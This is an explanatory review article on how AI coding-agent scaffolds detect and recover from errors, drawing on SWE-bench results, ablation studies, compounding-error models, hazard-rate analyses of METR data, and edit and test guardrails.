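# Error detection, recovery and self-verification in AI agent scaffolds

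## What a scaffold does and what it is said to add

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act. The model alone only turns text into more text. The program, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness, gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model writes, and returns the results. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and define the harness as everything except the model: the loop, the tools, the management of the model's input, and the safety controls. They treat "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms. An evaluation harness, by contrast, is a program that wraps a whole agent to grade it.

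The same model can score much higher in one scaffold than in another. A common explanation is that a good scaffold adds little knowledge of its own but lets the model run tests, notice its mistakes and go back to correct them. If that is right, low scores on long tasks often reflect mistakes the model could have corrected, and better checks are the easiest way to raise those scores. But if the gains come from something else, more checking will raise scores less than expected.

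### The agent loop

The smallest scaffold that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It has one tool (the command line), a list of messages, limits on cost and steps, and a loop. On each pass, the scaffold sends the whole list of messages to the model, and the model answers with some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, called the observation, to the end of the list. The loop ends when the model submits its work or hits a limit. The recorded sequence of actions and observations is called the run's trajectory.

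Larger scaffolds add more steps between the command and its execution. SWE-agent, a coding scaffold that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built for GPT-4-era models, never runs a malformed command. It returns an error message and requests another command until it receives a valid one.

A hypothetical bug fix shows the division of labour. A function in a small Python library splits restaurant bills, and a user complains that it divides 10.00 among three people into three shares of 3.33, which leaves out a cent.

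| Step | What the model does | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a search for the function | Runs the search and returns the code, which divides the total and rounds to the nearest cent |
| 2 | Writes a test that the shares must add up to the total, and asks to run it | Runs the test and returns the failure: 9.99 instead of 10.00 |
| 3 | Proposes a first edit: round every share up | Changes the file |
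| 4 | Asks to run the test again | Returns a new failure: 10.02 instead of 10.00 |
| 5 | Works out that three equal shares can never make 1,000 cents, and proposes a second edit: count in whole cents and hand the leftover cents out one by one | Changes the file |
| 6 | Asks for the new test and the library's existing tests | Runs them and returns that all pass |
| 7 | Submits | Stops the loop and saves the changes |

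The first edit was wrong, and the model had everything it needed to see that, since it could divide 1,000 by 3 as well at step 3 as at step 5. The scaffold supplied the number 10.02 while the model could still act on it, but no arithmetic or diagnosis. Recovery means getting back onto a working path within one run, as happened here between steps 4 and 6, whereas a retry discards the run and starts the task again.

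The search at step 1 gave the model information about the library that it could not have known, and no error was involved. The failure at step 4 exposed a mistake. Both reached the model through the scaffold's output, so it is hard to tell afterwards how much of a scaffold's value comes from information and how much from error correction.

Real runs look much like this one. Yang and colleagues charted SWE-agent's actions at each turn of its successful runs. The agent usually began by reproducing the bug or locating the faulty code, and from the fifth turn onwards its two most frequent actions were editing a file and running Python. This pattern could mean that the agent was repeatedly correcting its mistakes, or that it was building the fix in small pieces and running each one, with little to correct.

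### SWE-bench and the resolve rate

Much of the evidence comes from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. It kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, which has about 3,000 files on average. It must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

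After the run, the benchmark applies the patch and runs the tests that came with the human fix, which are hidden from the agent, plus a median of 51 further tests that check that existing features still work. The issue counts as resolved if every test passes, and the resolve rate is the percentage of issues resolved. An agent that writes its own test, as in the example above, checks its work against its own reading of the issue, so it can pass that test and still fail the hidden ones.

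Three later versions of SWE-bench matter here. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained bug fixes, small enough for experiments that need many runs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. OpenAI made it with the SWE-bench team in 2024 because, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), the original contained overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions and environments that were hard to set up. Verified turned out to have faulty tests too. The hardest of the three is SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues introduced in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of startups, and 858 are held back to test for overfitting later. Its reference fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, against 32.8 lines and 1.7 files in the original benchmark. Deng and colleagues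 also point out that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines, which leaves little room for a long chain of errors and repairs.

### Headroom and ablation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and several copies of a model that criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Elicitation headroom is the gap between a model's score in a default setup and its score with better prompting, tools or scaffolding.

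The size of that gap depends on which setup counts as the default. On SWE-bench Lite, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of tasks when it wrote a patch in one go from retrieved files, 11.0% with a plain command line, and 18.0% in SWE-agent. The gap is about 15 points if the first setup is the default and 7 if the second is. Both figures are lower bounds, because nobody knows the best possible scaffold.

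How much a scaffold adds also varies with the model and the task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (and part of that smaller spread is the difference between the two models). It also finds that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full commercial-style scaffold. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, where the agent has to write a whole program from scratch, the gains went to the strongest models. The gain available on one benchmark therefore can't be assumed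 to hold on another.

Researchers use ablation to find out which part of a scaffold produces the gain. They remove or disable one component, keep the rest, and measure the change. In *Harness^2* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 72.4 on a benchmark of coding, web and office tasks with a base scaffold and 80.8 with an improved one. The score fell to 75.5 without the improved scaffold's skills (stored instructions for recurring kinds of work), to 77.1 without its scripts, and to 79.3 without its prompt changes.

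If *B* is the base score, *F* the score of the full scaffold and *F*₋c the score with component *c* removed, a natural measure of that component's share is

(*F* − *F*₋c) / (*F* − *B*).

Removing the skills loses 5.3 of the 8.4 points gained, or 63%. The figure is 44% for the scripts and 18% for the prompts. These shares add up to 125% because the components depend on one another. If a skill calls a script, removing either one loses the same points. A claim like "60% of the gain comes from error recovery" is therefore ambiguous unless it also states what was left in place when the recovery parts were removed.

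### The recovery claim

The idea that scaffolds work by correcting errors is most plausible for long tasks. Ask a model without tools for the birth year of an obscure eighteenth-century organ builder. If the year was not in its training data, going over the answer again will not produce it. The model may come to doubt its answer and withdraw it, but the fact is still missing. (With a checker that graded every guess, the model could work through the century year by year. That would be search, and hardly anyone has such a checker for facts they do not know.)

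A model may know how to do every step of a fifty-step software task and still fail the task because it gets one step wrong. Fifty steps is a realistic length. In the SWE-bench Pro runs of Hu and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max took 44 steps on average in mini-SWE-agent, and the older Qwen3.5-Plus took 90. Many errors in such a run leave a trace, such as a failing test or a missing file, and a model that sees the trace often knows enough to undo the error.

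Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding agent Claude Code recommend giving the agent a check that returns a pass or a fail, because then "the loop closes on its own". Without one, the agent's only signal to stop is that the work looks done. This advice draws on the vendor's experience and comes with no measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found in transcripts of failed runs that newer models adapted to their mistakes, while an early GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. It also found that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback loops. Because the paper compares models, at least part of the improvement in recovery comes from the model rather than the scaffold.

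The stronger of the claim's two forms is that nearly all of what a scaffold adds comes from detecting and repairing errors. To test it, one would switch off all error detection and repair (rejection of faulty actions, test runs, review, rollback, retries) and keep the search tools, memory, stored procedures and computing budget. The score should then fall almost to the default. If most of the gain survives, the strong form is false. A large loss from removing a component that does no checking would also count against it. The skills in *Harness^2* look like such a component, but whether they are depends on their contents. Hu and colleagues gave their own agent skills that included guides to diagnosing failed tests and reviewing a submission, which are forms of error correction.

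The weak form of the claim is that a substantial part of the gain comes from detecting and repairing errors. No one has set a number for "substantial". A third of the headroom would surely qualify, but one or two points would usually be indistinguishable from noise, since a resolve rate near 50% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points. The evidence against the weak form would be a series of ablations, over several models and kinds of task, in which switching off the checks barely changes scores even though the trajectories contain errors to catch.

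The weak form also predicts that the losses should fall on runs in which something went wrong. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution* (2026) tested this with Qwen3.8-27B in two simulated household environments. Removing only the component that verifies progress and organises recovery cut success on failure-recovery cases from 39.2% to 27.7% in one environment and from 65.4% to 21.5% in the other. Routine execution stayed about the same or got slightly better. These results fit the prediction, but they don't show how much of the total gain comes from recovery, because that depends on how often an ordinary task runs into trouble.

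When removing a check in an ablation changes little, one possible reason is that the model was ignoring what the check returned. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents do act on such evidence.

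Four things besides recovery could explain why a scaffold improves an agent's results. The scaffold may supply information that the model never had, such as the contents of a file or a web page. It may supply memory, keeping track of what the model has already seen and done when the record of the run grows too long to use well. It may supply procedures, which are written instructions for how to do a type of task, so that fewer errors arise. Or it may use more computation through additional steps, tokens or attempts, some of which would have succeeded even if nobody had noticed a mistake. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains they measured mainly to structured tools and better-regulated exploration, which are closer to information and procedures than to recovery.

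An experiment can separate these if it counts errors as well as scores. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) did so with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 241 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science experiments. Its scaffold had cards with factual and procedural knowledge, a check on actions, and a memory of the current episode, each meant to prevent a type of error. Removing the cards raised the number of tasks with a factual or answer error from 4 to 28. Removing the check raised the number with its target error from 0 to 30, and removing the memory raised the number in which the agent kept repeating observations from 14 to 48. The three numbers do not rank the components, because each count uses its own definition of an error and each reduced scaffold ran only once. The strong form is still hard to defend for this system, because the cards and the memory each prevented errors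 that the action check did not prevent without them.

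## How errors accumulate over many steps and what recovery changes

What an error costs depends on how many steps the task has and on whether anything undoes it. Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, needs every step to be right, and never repairs anything. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

An agent with a 2% chance of error at each step has about a 36% chance of completing a 50-step task, assuming errors are independent and any one of them causes the task to fail.

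Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate *s*. With a per-step error rate *e*, the length is ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*) steps. An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps at an error rate of 2%, and one of about 69 steps at 1%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so a small gain in per-step accuracy can matter a great deal on a long task.

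### Detection, repair and false alarms

If a check after each step detects a share *d* of the errors and the agent repairs a share *r* of those, the error rate per step falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *dr*). With *d* at 80% and *r* at 75%, *dr* is 0.6. The error rate then falls from 2% to 0.8%, success over 50 steps rises from 36% to 67%, and the chance of success drops to 50% after 86 steps instead of 34. Because the two shares multiply, a low value of either limits the benefit. Detecting 95% of errors eliminates only 19% of them if the agent can repair only a fifth of those detected.

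Checks also raise false alarms, and an agent that believes one may rewrite work that was right. Let *f* be the probability that the check flags a correct step and the agent then spoils it. The error rate becomes

*e*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

When *f* is 1%, meaning one step in a hundred is spoiled, the error rate per step is about 1.8% and success over 50 steps drops back to 41%. This removes most of the gain from repairing 60% of the errors.

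| Steps | No recovery | 60% of errors repaired | 60% repaired, 1% of correct steps spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| 50 | 36% | 67% | 41% |
| 200 | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The check does more harm than good once *f* exceeds *dr* · *e*/(1 − *e*), which is about 1.2% here. This limit falls as models improve. If the error rate were 0.2%, the same check would have to spoil fewer than one correct step in 800 to be worthwhile, because correct steps would outnumber errors by about 500 to one. A review step that helped a weak model can therefore hurt a strong one.

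In the table, even this rather good check gains only 6 points on a five-step task, compared with 31 on a fifty-step task. A check that shows a small effect in an ablation on short tasks can therefore still have a large effect on longer ones.

This analysis relies on assumptions that real agents may violate. The formula treats every surviving error as fatal, which is often too pessimistic because an agent can notice a bad edit twenty steps later when a test fails. It also treats the error rate as constant across steps, regardless of earlier errors.

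### What success rates on longer tasks reveal

If errors compound at a constant rate, success should fall exponentially with task length. The best-known data on this come from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities and published the 2025 study of long software tasks. METR records how long skilled humans need for each task and reports an agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length here measures the human labour a task requires, and METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, warns against reading the time horizon as the time an AI can work independently.

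Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, which is its chance of failing in the next minute of a task if it has not failed yet. Minutes are measured by how long the task takes a human. Under this proposal, success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the agent's half-life is its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks. The proposal also predicts that an agent's horizon at 80% success should be 0.32 times its horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise.

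Ord read the constant-hazard fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". Humans seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of the tasks at an hour and a half and more than 20% at twelve hours, where a constant hazard would predict about 6%.

The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow from the success curve, though. An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs 60% of those errors has the same curve as one that makes errors on 0.8% of steps and repairs none. A constant hazard would at most show that recovery gets neither better nor worse as the task goes on.

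Hamilton (2026) soon cast doubt on the constant hazard itself by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *t* is the length of the task, *s* sets the scale and *k* determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower, and rises if it is higher. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones and about 0.37 for humans, and took the difference as a sign that humans correct their errors better. Based on this analysis, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

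The data don't favor Hamilton's curve over METR's. Hamilton's fitted better for seven language models and worse for seven others, and METR (2026) found that the two predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well. METR also found that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these few failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became much steeper and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change had only improved its results. Such failures would probably lower *k* too, and they may have little to do with what happens late in a long task.

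A deeper problem, which Ord raised in a 2025 footnote, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might have a half-life of four hours on the easy half of its tasks and fifteen minutes on the hard half, with a constant hazard within each task. On one-hour tasks, it would succeed at 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. On two-hour tasks, the figures would be 71%, under 1%, and about 36% overall, whereas a constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result would predict 20%. The hazard seems to fall with length even though the agent gets no safer as it works, because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones.

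*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves in general that a success curve of the kind Hamilton and METR fit, however well measured, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help test for one. In the example, the chance that two independent runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is about 36%, the same as for a single run on two-hour tasks, because two runs expose the agent to the same hazard twice. If the hazard rose within tasks, the agent would be more likely to succeed in both one-hour runs than in a single two-hour run.

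Applying this idea to METR's individual runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In an older release of the data, the five most capable models showed signs of a rising hazard. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody can verify from these data. And a rising hazard need not mean that errors lead to more errors, since the difficulty of a task for an agent may grow faster than the time a human needs.

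I think one figure that Zhao cites from Drew Nguyen and William Fithian matters more for the recovery claim than the dispute over *k*.

In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails the same task every time is making systematic errors, not the random ones that the compounding formula assumes. A check will help only if the agent can do the task once the error is pointed out.

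### Past errors that cause new ones

Success curves reflect planning, knowledge and difficulty as well as execution, so Sinha and colleagues built a task that isolates execution by removing the other three. The model receives the knowledge it needs as a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn it receives the plan as one word, looks up that word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the total.

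The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until about turn 69. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no more knowledge of them than of smaller ones.

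Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early mistake could not by itself produce the decline. That left two possible explanations, the growing length of the input and the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which is an effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But as the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell in small and large models alike. The researchers call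 this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its input, and a history full of mistakes is likely to be followed by more mistakes.

This means that the error rate rises over the run instead of staying constant. If it climbs evenly from 2% to 4% over 50 steps, the success rate is about 22%, compared with 36% at a constant 2%. It also means that a repair can leave some damage behind, because a scaffold that only adds to the list of messages keeps the faulty attempt in the model's context after the agent has fixed it.

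It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress, but an agent can do both without being influenced by its own errors. The results from the running-total task are better evidence that the effect exists, but they are little guide to its size elsewhere.

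### Shorter histories, self-checks and thinking

If visible errors cause new ones, hiding them should help. Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma3-12B's context to its most recent turns, and the model lasted longer with fewer turns in context. Their task, keeping a running total, suits this remedy unusually well because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent fixing a bug, by contrast, may need a file it read forty steps ago.

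Asking the model on each turn to verify its previous total, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, worked less well. Gemma3 models that reasoned in writing did better at first, but the checking filled their context window and their accuracy collapsed earlier. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating. The check was itself a long and error-prone task, so in the mathematical model above, *d* and *r* were low and *f* was not zero.

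Thinking mode removed self-conditioning. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of nothing but errors as after a clean one. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not have this effect. The training may have made the models favor correct answers over plausible continuations. Their reasoning also did not refer to earlier answers, and the setup deleted each turn's reasoning from the history, so there was less to imitate.

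This kind of immunity is different from recovery. A model that adds the right number to a wrong total avoids a new mistake, but the total is still wrong, and the experiment gave no credit for correcting it.

Thinking also let models complete more steps in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. This could mean either that the model rarely made errors or that it corrected them while reasoning.

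### Which context does the damage

A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), tested whether text other than the model's own errors can cause problems. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers, copy a code, and report whether the code had appeared before. With no extra text added, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

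Serval then inserted a block of text before every record. Irrelevant prose with made-up codes made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. A list of the codes that had already appeared, which was meant to help, also made the count go wrong in every run, and sooner. The median first error came at step 18 with the list and step 114 with the prose. The list did cut errors in recognising repeated codes to about a quarter. Neither block harmed the additions much, if at all.

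The list was the shorter of the two blocks, so length alone does not explain the difference. Serval first suspected the list's content and tested this with a block of exactly the same form whose codes never occurred in the ledger. This block broke the count in 19 of 20 runs, and so did the real list in a rerun. Serval withdrew the explanation based on content, although the comparison was too imprecise to show that the real list and its substitute are equally harmful. The cause may be the block's layout, but no experiment has yet shown this.

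Self-conditioning produces new errors, but an old error can also do harm by persisting, because each step builds on the one before. In another experiment, Serval altered one of the model's own lines after step 100 so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Sinha and colleagues would have scored each later step as correct, because the model added one every time.

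A message giving the true count before every record returned all 20 runs to that count, usually within one step. With the irrelevant prose, the count failed within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs without these messages and in none with them. Neutral text of the same length did not help. A single message after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which Serval could test it, 8 returned to the true count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later lost it again.

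These results come from one small model and a trivial count, and the experimenter supplied the true value. A scaffold can supply a true value only where it has its own reliable record, such as a count of the files it has processed or the output of a test it has just run.

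## Guardrails that reject faulty actions

A scaffold can check reliably, and with little compute, whether a file is still valid code. Some scaffolds check each edit as the model makes it and reject any that would stop the file from running, such as one that leaves out a bracket. Engineers call an automatic rule of this kind a guardrail.

### The edit guardrail in SWE-agent

Yang and colleagues added a guardrail on edits to SWE-agent in 2024 because models often edited the same few lines repeatedly. The usual cause was an earlier edit that had introduced a syntax error, such as a wrong indent or an extra bracket.

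To edit a file in SWE-agent, the model gives the first and last lines to replace and the new text. The scaffold makes the change and runs a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes without running it. Yang and colleagues turned on only eight of the linter's error codes, which cover broken syntax, bad indentation, undefined names, duplicate arguments and unreadable files. If the linter finds none of these errors, the scaffold keeps the edit and shows the model the updated file. Otherwise, it restores the old version and prompts the model to try again. The original code was well-formed, so any such error must have come from an edit.

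After a rejection, the model receives the linter's error, the lines as they would have looked after the edit, and the original lines. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out each part during development. Without the error, the model might misdiagnose its mistake. Without the attempted edit, it repeated the same faulty command more often. Without the original lines, it had to look back several turns for them, and it sometimes based its next edit on the rejected version because that was more recent.

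Without this guardrail, an agent would often still find a syntax error the next time it ran the file. The guardrail reports the error sooner and undoes the edit, so the next attempt starts from working code.

The rule can also block reasonable edits. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model removing an argument from a function. If it deletes the argument from the function's first line, the linter finds an undefined name further down and the scaffold rejects the edit. The model must first remove every use of the argument, or change everything in one edit, which is hard when the function is too long for the file viewer. This false alarm uses up a turn but doesn't damage the code. A guardrail is therefore worth having only if the errors it prevents outweigh the reasonable ways of working it blocks.

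On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with the full interface and 15.0% without the linter, so the guardrail accounted for 3 points, or nine tasks. Six runs of the full system scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the drop is larger than the usual variation between runs. Without the edit command, the model had to change files with ordinary shell tools and solved 10.3%. Some changes to parts of the interface that don't check for errors lowered the score by at least as much as removing the linter. Keeping all past output in the model's context, instead of only the last five results, lowered it by 3 points, and showing whole files instead of 100 lines at a time lowered it by 5.3.

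Even with the guardrail, editing was hard for GPT-4 Turbo. On the full SWE-bench, 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%) had at least one rejected edit, with a median of three in those runs and a maximum of 33. Of the 286 successful runs, 113 had at least one, or 39.5% (the paper prints 31.5%). An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually producing a valid edit, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%.

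This drop doesn't prove that one failure causes the next, because edits that fail once are probably harder. Yang and colleagues also counted a recovery only when a valid edit came directly after the rejected ones, which excluded cases where the agent looked something up before correcting the edit. Still, the figures suggest that detecting errors was easier than repairing them, since the linter caught every error it was set to look for and the agent repaired only somewhat more than half of them straight away.

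A linter accepts a valid edit even if the fix is incorrect or too narrow. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 248 failed runs on SWE-bench Lite. The agent had written an incorrect or too narrow fix in 52.0% of them, and had become stuck in a series of rejected edits in 23.4%.

### Enforced checks and advisory checks

Yang and colleagues compared a guardrail with no guardrail, so their result doesn't show whether the model benefited from the information or from the refusal. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVIACT*, tested the two separately. EviACT is a bug-fixing scaffold that works in fixed stages, with three guardrails between them:

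- **Retrieval** uses the log of the reproduced bug to choose three sections of code, and the model's edits must stay within them.
- **The compile gate** rejects a patch that is malformed, doesn't fit the files, or breaks the syntax or the build.
- **The test gate** requires a patch to pass tests that reproduce the bug before the scaffold runs the full test suite. If patches keep failing, it sends the agent back to choose other code.

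On SWE-bench, the model writes its own reproduction tests from the issue. Meng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on all 300 Lite tasks in each setup.

| Setup | Average resolve rate |
|---|---|
| No guardrails | 68.3% |
| Retrieval only | 70.3% |
| Compile gate only | 75.5% |
| Test gate only | 75.2% |
| All three, advisory | 72.7% |
| All three, enforced | 81.0% |

The compile gate alone added 7.2 points, more than half of the full 12.7-point gain, although it detects only malformed patches. That is a large gain for a 2026 model, and EviACT's edit format may be part of the cause. The model writes its edits as structured data with line numbers or as a diff (a list of changed lines), and some rejections may come from clerical errors that another format would avoid.

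Retrieval alone raised the share of tasks with a correct file among the agent's top three from 46% to 71%, but added only 2 points. Without it, the agent could search more widely and often still found the faulty file, but later and at a higher cost. With all three guardrails, the top-three share reached 94.6%, because retrieval could then use the failure log from the test gate as its query. The guardrails' separate gains sum to about 16 points, more than they achieved together.

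In the advisory setup, the scaffold ran the same checks and showed the model every result, but let it proceed regardless. Seeing the results added 4.4 points over having no guardrails, and enforcing the checks added another 8.3 (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 11.1). The advisory setup, with all three checks, did worse than a binding compile gate alone and cost over three times as much per task as full enforcement. This fits the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, in which agents rarely acted on evidence that they were wrong.

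Enforcement did not help on every task. A task counted as solved if at least two of three runs solved it. By that measure, 42 tasks were solved only with enforcement and 11 only with advice. Chance probably explains some of the 11. In others, the model may have written a faulty test that then blocked a correct patch.

The experiment also doesn't show which rule was most important to enforce. Meng and colleagues do give figures for the rule that sends the agent back to choose other code. It took effect in about 15% of the Lite tasks, and the agent then solved 24% of those, or 3.6% of all Lite tasks. The rule probably added less than that, since the agent might have solved some of them without it.

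EviACT's absolute scores may be too high, because the full test suite that a patch must pass before a run can end successfully may have included the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent would then have had feedback from the official grader (oracle feedback). Meng and colleagues classified 200 failed runs, 150 of them on SWE-bench, and had no separate category for patches that EviACT accepted but the hidden tests rejected. Such failures should occur when a model writes its own tests, so the lack of a category for them suggests this possibility. Comparisons between setups would be less affected than the scores, because all the setups would share this advantage.

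Instructions without any check appear to do even less than advisory checks. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested two prompts that agents received before editing, one about interpreting the issue and one about writing a test first. With the interpretation prompt, Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's went from 44.4% to 46.0%. With the test-first prompt, GPT-5's went from 44.4% to 44.0%.

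### A scaffold without an edit guardrail

The SWE-agent team later built the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, which has no linter or edit command. The team says it put a lot of emphasis on special interfaces in 2024, but that more capable models no longer need much of this. The SWE-bench team now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with it, according to developer Simon Willison's description of the February 2026 leaderboard.

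This result shows that a strong model can do well without an edit guardrail, though a guardrail might still help. The agent still gets some feedback, since the command line returns an error when code fails to run. Silent failures are harder to notice. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, point out that sed, a common shell command for replacing text, reports success even when the text to be replaced isn't in the file. An agent can then believe it has made a fix when the file hasn't changed.

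Xia and colleagues modified mini-SWE-agent so that models could write their own tools during a task. One model wrote an edit tool that prints a warning when it can't find the text to replace. On SWE-bench Verified, the option to write tools raised the resolve rate of all four models tested by 3 to 5 percentage points, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet going from 70.6% to 75.4%. The models also wrote search and analysis tools, so better feedback on edits can explain only part of this gain.

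In a smaller test of 50 tasks, the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% when given the same freedom. This happened because it didn't understand the purpose of creating tools and often got stuck in a loop.

### Whether stronger models need guardrails less

If stronger models need less help from the interface, the score gap between SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent should shrink as models improve. The scores below are for SWE-bench Verified. The first two rows come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, and the other two come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page that collects scores from other sources.

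| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4% | 76.0% | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.2% | 0.4 |

The gap nearly disappears with the strongest model, but the scaffolds differ in much more than a guardrail, so these are not controlled comparisons. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's models, which scored higher in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, than in one with only a command line. The difference was about 25 points for GPT-5 and 4 for the newer GPT-5.4, but 12 and 15 for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. Training may explain some of the difference, if OpenAI trained these models to work in Codex.

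An ablation in *CODESTRUCT* (2026) better isolates the effect of the edit command. The paper's scaffold lets a model read and edit code by structural units, such as whole functions, instead of by matching text. Without the structured edit command, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified fell only slightly, to 60.6%, but the model needed more attempts and much more computation. Without the structured reading command, its accuracy fell by 5.2 points.

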